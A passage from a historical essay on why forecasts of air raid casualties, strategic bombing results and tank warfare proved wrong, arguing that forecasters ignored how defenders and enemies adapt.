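The expected wave of mental illness did not come either. Fewer patients with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics, suicides among women fell by a fifth, and convictions for drunkenness halved over the war. Investigators found that absence from work after raids depended on damage to people's homes. Workers whose houses became permanently uninhabitable missed about six days. Thousands of people in Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside walked out to the countryside each evening to sleep, which a pre-war official would have called panic. Apart from those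 with badly damaged homes, they missed no more work than people who stayed.

The planners underestimated one problem, homelessness. The government had planned in detail for deaths and psychiatric casualties, but homelessness took it by surprise. Titmuss estimates that a ton of high explosive on a large city destroyed ten houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80 more. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes.

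### How much of the error lay in the tonnage

The 1939 forecast for London was 700 tons of bombs a day at 50 casualties a ton, or 35,000 casualties a day. Government records for 1940 and 1941 show about 93,000 casualties in the London region and 8,200 tons of bombs. Nearly all of these came during the Blitz, which lasted about 246 days, so the average was about 33 tons and 380 casualties a day. The casualty forecast was about 93 times too high.

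The tonnage of bombs dropped is much less certain than the number of casualties. British officials estimated the tonnage mostly from the number of German aircraft. For seven heavy raids, the German air force claimed 2.7 times the British estimate. The table shows how the explanation changes depending on which tonnage is used.

| | Forecast | Result, British tonnage | Result, German tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
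| Tons a day on London | 700 | 33 | 90 |
| Casualties a ton | 50 | 11 | 4 |
| Casualties a day | 35,000 | 380 | 380 |

According to the British figures, the forecasters overestimated the tonnage of bombs by a factor of 21 and the casualties per ton by a factor of 4.4. According to the German figures, the factors are about 8 and 12. The total error is about the same, but with the German figures the larger error is in the casualties per ton rather than the tonnage.

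The true figure probably lies between the two. Titmuss prefers 15 to 20 casualties a ton for night raids on large cities, but he counts only high explosive, while the table also includes fire bombs. He suspected that many bombs meant for Britain fell in the sea or in remote places. According to Historic England, the public heritage body, over 700 tons of high explosive fell on London on the night of 10 May 1941, killing about 1,300 people and seriously wounding 1,600. RealClearHistory's *The Blitz At 85, Part 2* (2025) gives 500 tons, 568 dead and 1,256 seriously injured for the raid on Coventry in November 1940. Both of these well-known raids killed or seriously injured about four people per ton, where the Home Office had expected 48. That is between the London averages for 1940 and 1941, which were 5.6 a ton on the British tonnage and 2.1 on the German, leaving out the slight injuries that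 made up half of the city's casualties.

The May raid also shows that Germany could deliver the forecast daily weight of bombs at least once, and that the forecasters' mistake was expecting it to do so every day.

### What shelters and evacuation explain

Adaptation can explain part of the error in the casualty ratio, because the British changed where and how they slept. Greater London lost 17 per cent of its population around the outbreak of war in 1939, and 12 per cent between the middle of 1940 and the middle of 1941. Many of the first group came back, but even if none had, the city would have held 27 per cent fewer people. If casualties fell in proportion, evacuation would account for a factor of about 1.4 in the error.

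Shelters probably did slightly more. In December 1940, only about half the people in several South London boroughs who had a shelter nearby used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if all of them had, deaths and serious injuries among those exposed to a medium-sized bomb would have halved. That implies that a person in a shelter ran a third of the risk of someone outside, since average risk would then be ⅔ of the outside risk with half the people sheltering and ⅓ with everyone sheltering. It also implies that shelters had already cut casualties by a third, a factor of 1.5.

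Together the two account for a factor of about 2, but the forecast was wrong by a factor of between 4 and 12. Even 2 is too high, because Londoners had also sheltered in 1917 and 1918, so the original ratio already included the benefit. Most of the error must come from the handful of raids used to calculate the figure of 50 casualties a ton. Even in the most crowded parts of London, with more than 40 people to the acre, Titmuss found only about 20 casualties a ton.

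*Battle for London* credits the RAF, and to a lesser extent civil defence, with the fall in London's weekly casualties from about 3,400 in the first seven weeks to under 500 in the twelfth. Wartime newspapers had a strong incentive to credit British defences. By the twelfth week German bombers were also attacking Coventry, Birmingham and other cities, so part of the fall in London came from casualties shifting to those cities.

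### The bomber will always get through

Stanley Baldwin made the best-known forecast of the period on 10 November 1932, when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." Baldwin, a former and future prime minister then serving in the Cabinet, was speaking in a debate about disarmament. He warned that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing, because defenders would have so much sky to watch (transcript, Speakola 1932). Advocates of air power later used his words to promote the bomber, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Threat*.

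The British press of the 1930s did not often quote the remark. In his talk *Facing Armageddon*, on Airminded, Holman had called it widely quoted at the time, but he corrected himself in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) after searching a newspaper archive. Still, the fear of bombing was common. Novelists, doctors and military writers described a "knock-out blow", a surprise attack that would destroy London and force a surrender within days or weeks.

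Baldwin was roughly right about the defences of 1932. Observers could usually detect bombers only when they crossed the coast, about 50 miles from London. A bomber took around half an hour to cover that distance in the First World War, but only about ten minutes by the late 1930s. Before the bombers reached London, the defenders had to report the raid and get fighters into the air and up to the bombers' height. In the early 1930s they had five to ten minutes to spare if nothing went wrong, and air exercises seemed to confirm how hard interception was.

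Radar, which locates aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, removed the difficulty that Baldwin had identified, because the defenders no longer had to search the whole sky. In 1939 Britain set up a chain of coastal stations that could detect aircraft 120 miles out. This raised the warning distance for London from 50 miles to 170, which gave 34 minutes' warning of bombers flying at 300 miles an hour instead of ten.

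The German air force then adapted too. In September 1940, after heavy losses by day, it moved most of its bombing to the night, when fighters could seldom find their targets. Radar did not stop the Blitz, but it helped to prevent the daylight attack that British planners had expected. In 1924 they had assumed that three-quarters of the bombs would fall by day. If the defenders had prevented all of the daylight bombing, and none of it had moved to the night, they would have cut the attack to a quarter of the tonnage forecast.

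Even on these generous assumptions, adaptation accounts for a factor of 4 in the tonnage and 2 in the casualty ratio, or about 8 in total. The forecast was 93 times too high, so a factor of nearly 12 remains. Much of that came from misjudging the enemy. According to Biddle's *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002), the British assumed Germany had built its air force mainly for independent long-range bombing, but the Germans had designed it mainly to support the army. The fall of France should have made the forecast too low, since German bombers could then fly from bases much closer to London than the planners had assumed.

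### When a forecast prompts the reply

A warning can prove wrong because it prompts precautions, as Admiral Jellicoe's warning about submarines partly did in 1917. The same was true of the raid forecasts to some extent. Titmuss considers the official picture of the coming war the most important single influence on Britain's emergency services, including the evacuation scheme. When aircraft raids were the main danger, children under 15 went to hospital with raid injuries at less than half the rate of women aged 15 to 64, which he attributes to evacuation. The research that led to radar began as an unlikely search for a death ray, and Holman argues in *Facing Armageddon* that Britain had radar in time only because people were worried and looking hard for an answer.

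The forecast of gas attacks is harder to judge. In 1938 planners expected a quarter of the bomb load to be gas, and Britain had already made millions of masks. No gas attack came. The masks may have persuaded Germany that gas was not worth using, but fear of retaliation would also explain why Germany didn't use it.

The preparations also hurt people, so a planner who exaggerates a danger to be safe may be shifting harm to others. In February 1939 the government told Parliament that it could find 200,000 beds within a day, partly by sending patients home, according to Hansard (1939), the official record. When war came, hospitals discharged many tuberculosis patients who were still infectious, and Titmuss thinks this probably contributed to the rise in tuberculosis deaths in 1940 and 1941. During the Blitz, London's public hospitals were dangerously overcrowded with the old and the chronically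 ill, while charitable hospitals kept beds empty for casualties. The state paid for the empty beds, which gave those hospitals a financial reason to keep them.

### Munich

In September 1938 Britain and France, which might otherwise have fought to protect Czechoslovakia, agreed at Munich to let Germany take its border regions. Three years later Churchill, by then prime minister, told the head of the RAF, Charles Portal, that the Air Staff's exaggerated picture of destruction had "played a definite part in the desertion of Czecho-Slovakia". He also complained that the government had provided 750,000 beds for air raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. The complaint was fair, although his bed figures do not match Titmuss's.

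Churchill was a partisan witness. He had opposed the agreement, and in 1941 he was resisting Portal's request for 4,000 heavy bombers to break German morale, a plan that relied on the same belief about civilians. Biddle still supports his main point. The RAF had spent nearly two decades telling the public how powerful bombers were, partly to justify its existence as a separate service. She writes that when Germany rearmed, those claims deterred Britain itself.

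Fear of bombing was only one influence on the ministers who went to Munich, and nobody can say whether they would have gone to war if the forecast had been more accurate. Delaying the war also had some military value, because the radar chain was not ready until 1939. But the forecast affected policy two years before anyone could test it. Churchill had helped to spread the fear in 1934, when he warned that bombing would make millions of Londoners flee the city.

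## Wartime surveys: the bombing of Germany

The British Air Staff, which had forecast that bombing would ruin London, expected its own bombers to do the same to Germany. By 1941 American officers had also calculated how many aircraft it would take to break the German economy. British and American investigators later checked such forecasts, first with photographs bomber crews took over Germany and then by inspecting the bombed factories.

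### Breaking the people or breaking the economy

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, published the best-known theory of victory by bombing in the 1920s. He wanted an air force to destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground and then attack cities, and, like Baldwin, he thought the sky was too large to defend. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints, he described fire and poison gas paralysing a city in a day. When the news reached other cities, normal life there would become impossible because people would expect to be next. Douhet predicted "a complete breakdown of the social structure", after which the people would force an end to the war. He thought this could take less than a week, whatever the army and navy did. He did not consider what civilians might do to protect themselves, such as digging shelters or moving away.

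American airmen at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, preferred to attack the economy. They taught that bombers should hit a few industries on which the others depended. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume on war and civilians, they did not intend to break morale by attacking civilians, and many Americans had moral objections to doing so. The plants in the chosen industries were small targets, visible only by day. Few fighters could fly as far as the bombers, so the bombers would fly in tight formations and defend themselves with their own guns.

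Biddle finds that both theories rested on the belief that modern urban societies are fragile. British and American airmen tested their ideas in exercises whose rules favoured the bomber, and they dismissed evidence from the Spanish Civil War because it was not a war between major powers.

### The American plan of 1941

In the summer of 1941 a small group of officers wrote AWPD-1, a plan for the air war against Germany. Most of them had taught at the Tactical School, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. The plan, reproduced in *Victory Plan (Part B)*, called for 6,860 bombers to destroy 154 targets in six months.

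| Target system | Targets | Bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 50 | 2,240 |
| Railways | 30 | 1,330 |
| Canals and inland ports | 17 | 770 |
| Synthetic oil | 27 | 1,190 |
| Aircraft, aluminium and magnesium plants | 30 | 1,330 |

The planners started from the accuracy of American crews on practice ranges in 1940, where a bomb dropped from 20,000 feet had a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square. Counting each aircraft as one bomb, they concluded that 220 aircraft would have at least a 90 per cent chance of scoring one hit. A group sending 36 aircraft at a time would need about six missions to reach that number.

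The planners expected bombing errors to be 2.25 times as large in combat as in practice. The number of bombs needed grows with the square of the error, so they needed about five times as many, which brought the requirement for each target to 30 group missions, or 1,080 flights. A group could fly eight missions a month for the six summer months, 48 in all. The 154 targets required 98 groups of 70 aircraft each.

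AWPD-1 called for the full offensive to start in April 1944 and destroy the last target by September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*. The planners hoped that success would make an invasion unnecessary.

The planners knew that fighters intercepted most daylight raids, and that nearly all of these fighters were near the coast, leaving the interior of Germany almost undefended. They wrote that Germany would probably reorganise these defences promptly if bombers began to fly deeper by day. But they calculated how many replacement aircraft to build from the loss rate at the time, 20 per cent of combat aircraft a month. On their own schedule, that was about 4 per cent of the bombers on each mission. The calculation made no allowance for the reorganisation they thought probable.

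The planners concluded that large formations of fast, high-flying and well-armed bombers could get through. Part of their evidence was a report that a single British squadron had shot down 22 fighters while losing two bombers. They admitted that nobody had shown a better bomber could beat a fighter, and they recommended building 13 experimental escorts.

The planners gave less attention to repair. They assumed that one heavy attack would destroy a target and that an occasional small one would stop the Germans from rebuilding it. They also believed that the German economy had little to spare, because nearly 17 million men were in the armed forces or arms works and the railways were full. For the same reason, they halved their projection of the German air force's growth.

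### What the cameras recorded

British bombers flew mostly at night, because the British had lost too many aircraft in daylight raids early in the war. Crews navigated by the stars, visible landmarks and wind forecasts that were often wrong, as one speaker explains in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993). They nevertheless reported good results.

In August 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named Butt check these reports. Butt examined more than 600 photographs from night raids in June and July and compared the place in each with the position the crew had reported. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), reports that one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three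 over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon.

About a third of the crews sent out did not claim to have attacked. Counting them, about two in nine of all crews came within five miles of the target. A circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the bombs counted as successful must have fallen in fields.

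Butt acknowledged that his method had limits. Crews had taken nearly half the photographs before or after they dropped their bombs, and a banking aircraft could photograph the wrong place. He measured where the aircraft were but could not establish what the bombs had damaged. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby objected that the weather had been unusually bad, that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights, and that squadron commanders gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later said that the cameras went to the best crews. Sir Richard Peirse, Harris's predecessor, argued that such poor aim could not have caused the damage "known to have been achieved". But Biddle points out that most of that knowledge came from the crews' own accounts.

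The Air Staff responded by targeting whole towns, which were easier for crews to find than factories. Planners took the German raid on Coventry in November 1940 as their yardstick. The Germans had dropped about a ton of bombs for every 800 people, which cut the town's activity by 63 per cent, and recovery had taken 35 days. The planners supposed that six such raids, a month apart, would leave a town beyond recovery.

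Air Staff planners chose 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants. At one ton of bombs a month for every 800 people, the plan called for 18,750 tons a month. The planners expected only a quarter of the aircraft to attack their targets, so the force had to carry 75,000 tons a month. Portal based his request for 4,000 heavy bombers on this figure, and in September 1941 he told Churchill that they could break Germany in six months.

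The calculation allowed for inaccurate bombing, but not for what townspeople might learn between raids. Churchill answered that bombing had strengthened the British people and that ground defences and night fighters would probably overtake the bombers. Portal replied that informed observers thought German morale was much more vulnerable than British.

### The ball-bearing raids

In November 1944 the US secretary of war set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, with places for 300 civilians and 850 soldiers. According to its summary report of September 1945 (reprinted 1987), its teams followed the front line so closely that four members died. They inspected several hundred factories, cities and other areas, collected official records, and questioned thousands of Germans, including almost every surviving leader. They could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory.

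The most direct test of the Tactical School's theory was the bombing of Schweinfurt, where factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the town and 36 did not return. In September, bearing production there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. On 14 October the Americans sent 228 bombers, which flew beyond the range of their escorts. Of these, 62 were lost and 138 came back damaged.

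These losses were 18 and 27 per cent of the force, while AWPD-1 implied about 4 per cent. At 4 per cent, a bomber has about a 72 per cent chance of surviving eight missions, the number it would fly in a month under the plan. At 27 per cent, the chance is 8 per cent. The Americans stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

Germany used the time to disperse its ball-bearing industry, under an official with unlimited priority for men and materials. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. The bombs had wrecked buildings but done much less harm to the machines inside. Production had recovered fully by the autumn of 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

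Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, said after the war that concerted and continuous attacks on all the ball-bearing factories would have brought arms production to a standstill in four months. His claim is compatible with the Survey's finding. The planners may have picked a good target but been unable to attack it again before it was repaired, because German fighters would have shot down too many bombers.

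### Factories and morale

Aircraft factories recovered even faster. During the last week of February 1944, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, but the German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. A special staff under Speer's ministry split production among small plants and made fuller use of existing machines.

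The planners were badly wrong to believe that the German economy was strained. German industry had worked mostly single shifts, employed fewer women than in the First World War and kept civilian consumption high, because Hitler expected a short war. Arms production tripled after Speer took office in early 1942. Much of this growth was not a response to bombing, since it began before the heavy raids, but the unused capacity also helped factories replace what bombs destroyed.

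The attacks on cities killed at least 305,000 people and made 7.5 million homeless, by the Survey's estimates. Its interviewers questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found that morale had fallen sharply. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and most of all wanted the war to end, but they kept going to work. Absenteeism rose and productivity fell somewhat towards the end, but the Survey's study of ten bombed cities found that production usually recovered within a few weeks of an attack.

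Douhet correctly predicted that bombing would make people miserable, but he was wrong about how they would respond. The Survey thought that Germans would have voted to end the war long before the surrender but could not act on their discontent in a police state. In 1944 the authorities arrested one German in a thousand for a political offence. The interviews took place after the defeat, when people had reason to say that they had never believed in victory, so the interviews are weaker evidence about feelings than factory records are about work.

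### Escorts, oil and trains

The Allies in turn had to adapt to the German defences. Long-range fighters were the obvious answer, but British and American leaders had doubted that they would work. In June 1941 Churchill told Portal that British fighters had to have a longer range. Portal answered that long-range fighters could not hold their own against short-range ones, and Churchill replied that this closed many doors. American planners had imagined an escort as a heavily armoured aircraft that stayed beside the bombers and fired back.

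The American P-51 Mustang proved Portal wrong. It reached the front in December 1943, and by late February 1944, a little over four months after the second Schweinfurt raid, bombers were again flying deep into Germany by day. The Americans also began ordering escorts to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. They claimed to have destroyed 3,450 German fighters in the first three months of 1944. Such claims are usually too high, but German air generals told the Survey that they had only 80 operational aircraft in France on D-Day in June.

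Germany could build aircraft faster than it could replace experienced pilots, and later it ran short of fuel. Fighter deliveries reached 3,375 in September 1944, yet few of those aircraft appeared in combat. The Survey could not explain what had happened to the rest, but it suggested losses in transit, a lack of pilots or petrol, and exaggerated production figures as possible reasons.

In May 1944 the bombers turned to the synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal and supplied nearly all of Germany's aviation petrol. Production of this petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs, dispersal and underground plants, but an oil plant was too large and complex to divide among small workshops.

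Bombers stopped the largest plant, Leuna, on 12 May, and several thousand workers had it partly running in about ten days. Bombers hit it again on 28 May, but by early July it was back at 75 per cent of capacity. The Allies attacked it 22 times in all, in 6,552 bomber flights, and held its average output to 9 per cent of capacity. The fuel shortage then spread to the armed forces. Pilots trained for fewer hours, and in early 1945 the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol.

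The Survey called the attack on railways and canals the decisive blow to the economy. Freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons a week in August 1944 to 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Coal could no longer leave the Ruhr, so factories far from any bombing stopped for lack of fuel. Dispersal had saved the aircraft industry, but it now made things worse because the scattered workshops depended on trains to bring their parts together.

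### The dispute over what bombing achieved

Noble Frankland, who flew as a navigator before he co-wrote the official history, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that the bombing offensive had very little effect on Germany's ability to fight until July 1944 and a very great effect afterwards. He blamed the early results on poor intelligence, a small force, bad navigation and, above all, the RAF's flawed doctrine that bombers could get through without first winning control of the air.

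Other historians disagree mostly about how much the last year of bombing contributed to the Allied victory. Wang (2026) reviews the debate in *Understanding Optimism*. Richard Overy counts bombing among the decisive elements in that victory, though he thinks it achieved little before March 1942. Basil Liddell Hart thought that the bombers did not command the sky until October 1944. Biddle concludes that the campaign never bore out the claims of its boldest advocates. Wang argues that British leaders were not irrational to persist, given the theory and technology they had.

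The disagreement is hard to settle because Germany was losing territory as well as factories. Monthly steel output in Germany and the occupied countries fell by 1.57 million tons between July and December 1944, and the Survey attributed 490,000 tons of that, nearly a third, to lost territory. Soviet troops, not bombers, finally ended Romania's oil deliveries. The Survey admitted that it could not isolate the effect of the late city raids because so many other things were going wrong at once. It still judged air power decisive in western Europe, but armies finished the war, whereas Douhet and the AWPD-1 planners had hoped that bombers might make them unnecessary.

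### Which errors came from ignoring the enemy's reply

AWPD-1 stated its assumptions as numbers, so some of its errors can be examined separately, including a large one in bombing accuracy. If bombing errors followed a normal distribution, the planners' combat figures imply that about half of the bombs would fall within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The Survey found that only about 20 per cent did. Under the same distribution, a small target would receive less than a third of the hits the planners expected, so it would need about 3,600 flights instead of 1,080.

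Leuna took 6,552 bomber sorties, nearly twice as many again. Repeated repair explains part of the remaining gap, but Leuna was also the biggest and best-defended oil plant, and a smoke screen and winter weather spoiled several attacks. The accuracy error was also partly due to the enemy. Fighters forced the bombers into formations too wide for all their bombs to hit a small target, and anti-aircraft guns left less time for aiming.

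Weather mattered less. AWPD-1 planned for 48 missions per group in six months, but the American planners who revised it in 1942 expected only 35 days of suitable weather, according to *Requirements for Air Ascendancy Tab B European Theatre*. At 35 missions per group, the force would have had to be about 1.4 times as large to fly the same total number of missions.

The planners' mistake about spare capacity is harder to classify. Misjudging how much slack the German economy had in 1941 was an economic error, but the slack protected Germany only because Speer's officials used it. The clearest errors about adaptation concern fighters and repair. Bomber losses at Schweinfurt were five to seven times what the plan implied. The planners also expected occasional small attacks to prevent rebuilding, but at Leuna it took a year of heavy raids.

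Allied planners made the opposite mistake with electric power, overestimating Germany's ability to adapt. AWPD-1 assigned more bombers to it than to any other target system, but the Allies never attacked it systematically, partly because they believed that Germany would simply switch power from one region to another. The Survey found that the grid lacked the spare capacity to do this, and that German officials had feared the Allies would notice. Destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of generating capacity, close to the 1941 estimate. The revised plan had warned that destroyed turbines might take 18 months to two years to replace. Nobody tested the Survey's conclusion, and German repair crews had surprised the Allies before.

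## Combat records: tanks and anti-tank weapons

The causes of tank losses are easier to establish than the effects of bombing Germany, which investigators had to separate from the other problems of a collapsing economy. Tank battles are smaller, and someone can often examine a wreck and work out what destroyed it. The record also covers more than a century, during which forecasters have claimed both that tanks would be unstoppable and that some new weapon had made them obsolete.

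### Cambrai

On 20 November 1917 the British army attacked at Cambrai, in northern France, with 476 tanks, 378 of them fighting vehicles. The artillery opened fire only as the attack began, rather than warning the Germans with days of shelling. The tanks crushed the barbed wire and dropped bundles of wood into the trenches so they could drive across. In places the British advanced about five miles in a day, and church bells rang in Britain to celebrate.

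By evening 179 tanks were out of action. Enemy fire had hit 65 of them, 71 had broken down and 43 were stuck. Since nearly two thirds of the losses were not caused by enemy fire, a forecast that the first day's advance would continue would have been wrong even if the Germans had done nothing.

Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked with small groups of infantry that slipped past strongpoints, and they soon regained about as much ground as they had lost. Most of the tanks had already left the battlefield, so this was hardly a response to them. German adaptations to the tank were more modest and took longer. Commanders moved field guns close to the front, widened trenches and laid mines, and in 1918 they issued a rifle large enough to pierce a tank's armour.

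### Fuller and Liddell Hart

J. F. C. Fuller, the chief staff officer of Britain's Tank Corps, had helped plan Cambrai. In May 1918 he proposed what became known as Plan 1919. Fast tanks would drive through the front and attack the German headquarters behind it. Heavier tanks, infantry and artillery would then attack the troops left without commanders. He wanted nearly 5,000 tanks, including a new type that could do 20 miles an hour, when the fastest British tank in service could do about eight.

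The war ended before anyone could try the plan, and the new tank never entered service. Even with the tank, the plan might have worked only once, because the Germans could have moved or guarded their headquarters after the first raid. Soon after the war, Fuller argued that tanks could replace infantry and cavalry altogether. By 1932 he had given more thought to the defender and described tank forces operating from bases that anti-tank guns protected.

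Basil Liddell Hart, a former infantry officer who became a military journalist, first underrated how much defenders would learn, and later how much attackers would. In 1925 he predicted that armies would consist mainly of tanks and aircraft, with a few infantrymen riding along as "land-marines". By 1939 he believed modern defences were so strong that an attack would usually fail unless the attacker had a very large advantage. The following year Germany defeated France in six weeks, with fewer tanks than France and Britain combined.

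### From 1940 to 1943

In May 1940, German infantry and engineers crossed the river Meuse at Sedan in rubber boats, under cover of heavy bombing. The tanks followed over a bridge, although the breakthrough looked like a triumph of the tank. The French defenders had few anti-tank guns and little behind them. In early June, on the river Somme, other French units held villages and woods in depth, with guns covering every side, and German tank units lost heavily. By then France had too few reserves to stop the Germans who got past.

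Two years later defenders had better guns and knew how to hide them. At El Alamein in October 1942, a British battalion with 19 anti-tank guns, dug into a slight hollow, knocked out more than 30 German and Italian tanks in a day. At Medenine in Tunisia the following March, dug-in British guns destroyed about 50 German tanks in a day. Before the German attack at Kursk in July 1943, the Soviet army spent about three months laying minefields and building several lines of defence. The northern half of the attack stopped after about ten miles.

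Adaptation therefore took about three weeks if the reply at the Somme counts as effective, and more than two years if the reply had to stop the attack. The reply did not make tanks obsolete. The Soviet, American and British armies used thousands of them in their advances of 1943 to 1945, usually with infantry and artillery helping to open the way.

### Sinai, October 1973

Israel had beaten Egypt in 1967 partly by charging Egyptian positions with tanks that had no infantry beside them. The Egyptians studied that defeat. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), their soldiers had often run because they had nothing that could stop a tank at close range, so Egypt equipped its infantry with two Soviet weapons. The RPG-7, a shoulder-fired rocket, was effective at up to several hundred metres, and the Sagger, a wire-guided missile, reached 3,000 metres. Israeli commanders, meanwhile,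 had made another static forecast by concluding that the methods of 1967 would work again.

On 6 October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Missile teams moved five to ten kilometres inland and set ambushes. According to Heitman, tanks, guns and more missile teams fired from raised ramparts on the Egyptian bank. Small groups of Israeli tanks drove into the ambushes as they tried to rescue the garrisons along the canal. Within 24 hours, 150 to 160 of Israel's roughly 250 tanks in Sinai were out of action. One brigade went from 50 tanks to 11. On 8 October an Israeli battalion charged into another ambush and lost nearly all its tanks.

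The Israelis adapted during the battle. The Sagger needed 20 to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range, so one tank in each formation watched for launches and warned the others to take cover. Tanks also fired at the launch point, because an operator who flinched lost control of the missile. The best answer was the old tactic of using infantry to protect the tanks from missile teams and tanks to protect the infantry from enemy tanks. Israeli units also stopped charging and waited for the Egyptians to attack. When the Egyptians did, on 14 October, they lost more than 200 tanks in a day, mostly to accurate long-range fire from Israeli tanks.

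The CIA estimated that adaptation took four or five days. On the night of 15 October, Israeli forces began crossing the canal in the other direction. The Modern War Institute's *Penetrate Disintegrate and Exploit* (2024) treats this offensive as a model of successful large-scale manoeuvre.

The Israeli response was incomplete, however. West of the canal the Israelis advanced about 13 kilometres a day, compared with more than 30 in 1967. Cautious leaders and stubborn Egyptian troops also slowed them, so the missiles account for only some of the difference. Israeli infantry had trained to ride beside the tanks, and when the new tactics forced them to fight on foot, they suffered more casualties than they might have otherwise.

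Israel lost 150 tanks on the first day of the war. A forecaster who assumed the same loss on each of the eighteen days would have predicted 2,700, more than Israel owned. It lost about 500 on both fronts, though this figure isn't quite comparable with the first day's, because many of the first 150 tanks were back in service within days. The CIA concluded that missiles were the main cause of losses only for the first two or three days, and that enemy tanks had hit at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war.

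That conclusion rested on a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks. Saggers had certainly destroyed eight of them, and the analysts put the missile's share at between 6 and 25 per cent. They warned that the sample was biased. Many wrecks were in Egyptian hands, probably including a good number that Saggers had hit, and the sample left out tanks that Israeli workshops had repaired. The low figure for missiles is therefore weak evidence of how many tanks they damaged.

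The war at sea provides a cleaner comparison. The Styx, a Soviet anti-ship missile, had hit with three of four shots at an Israeli destroyer in 1967 and eight of nine in a war between India and Pakistan. At that rate, about 42 of the 50 or so that Egypt and Syria fired at Israeli boats in 1973 would have hit. None did. Israel had built small, fast boats, which launched clouds of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar and then steered straight towards the missile to present a smaller target. The Egyptian and Syrian crews made this easier by firing from as far away as they could.

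### Obituaries for the tank

Three years before the war, Major W. Lennon, an Australian army engineer, published *The Tank is Dead*. He argued that missiles, rockets and mines had advanced so far that armies should stop trying to protect a useful tank with conventional armour. He expected future armies to rely on fast wheeled vehicles with missiles and light armour. Lennon considered possible countermeasures, such as magnetic shields or small missiles that would shoot down incoming ones, but he thought only a breakthrough of that size could save the tank.

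The losses of October 1973 seemed to prove him right. By the mid-1970s many people thought tanks were obsolete, according to *Military Power* (2004), by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle. But in April 1974 the British defence secretary, Roy Mason, told Parliament there was "no reason so far to doubt" that the tank would remain essential (Hansard, 1974).

James Digby of RAND, an American research institute, made a more careful forecast in September 1974. His basic claim in *Precision-Guided Munitions* (Digby, 1974) was that a weapon that could find its target could now usually hit it. He expected armies of the 1990s to fight in squads of three or four, on foot or in cheap vehicles, and to call in missiles from far behind the front. He marvelled that a $3,000 missile could destroy a $500,000 tank, but added that nobody had yet worked out how many missiles a whole front would need.

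Digby also gave an example, which he said was not a forecast. A NATO division faces 1,000 tanks and wants to stop 800. Its own tanks, artillery and mines stop 100, and aircraft and helicopters stop 400 in 350 flights. The division's 250 ground missile launchers must stop the other 300, or 1.2 each. Digby expected attackers to use smoke and shell the missile crews. If these tactics halved the number of tanks stopped by the aircraft, helicopters and launchers, the division would stop 450 tanks, and 550 would get through instead of 200.

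Digby had said at the outset that he would say little about countermeasures, and several arrived within a decade. Britain had been working since the 1960s on composite armour, which uses layers of different materials to disrupt the jet of metal from a missile's warhead. America's M1 tank carried a version of it from 1980. Israel covered its tanks with explosive blocks that disturb the jet as it forms, and used them in Lebanon in 1982. Missile makers then developed warheads with two charges, one to set off the block and one to pierce the armour behind it. *Tanks are Not Dead. They Do Need to Change* (Janovsky, 2026) describes the next development, missiles such as the American Javelin that strike the thin armour on top of a tank.

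After American tanks came through the Gulf War of 1991 with almost no losses, many commentators called the M1 invincible. Like the earlier forecasts against the tank, this one assumed that the enemy would not adapt. The war in Ukraine did come to resemble Digby's picture of small squads, cheap vehicles and remotely piloted aircraft, but some thirty years later than he expected.

### Biddle's argument

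Stephen Biddle wrote *Military Power* to explain why forecasts of land war kept failing in both directions. He argued that since 1918 how armies use their forces has usually mattered more than their numbers or technology. *Retrospective*, an Australian Army Journal essay on Lennon's forecast, quotes his definition of the "modern system". In battle it means cover, concealment, dispersal, small units that move independently, and combined arms (infantry, tanks and artillery used together), and on a larger scale it means defending in depth, keeping reserves and concentrating forces at chosen points. Armies that do all this, Biddle wrote, insulate themselves from "the full lethality of their opponents' weapons".

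Biddle's evidence included three battles that theories based on numbers or technology explain badly. In March 1918 German infantry broke through British trenches when defensive weapons were supposed to dominate. In July 1944, during Operation Goodwood in Normandy, a British force with many more tanks and control of the air failed to break through a deep German defence. In 1991 an American cavalry regiment destroyed a much larger Iraqi force with very few losses. Biddle also studied computer simulations of the 1991 battle, in which American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries.

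According to the theory, one reason static forecasts fail is that they calculate a weapon's effect on targets in the open, where a skilled army spends very little time. An army can also disperse and hide faster than engineers can design new armour, which is consistent with the four or five days the Israelis needed to adapt in 1973. But the army must already have the skill to do this. Egypt's troops had rehearsed the canal crossing many times, and the CIA found that they did badly once the rehearsed part was over.

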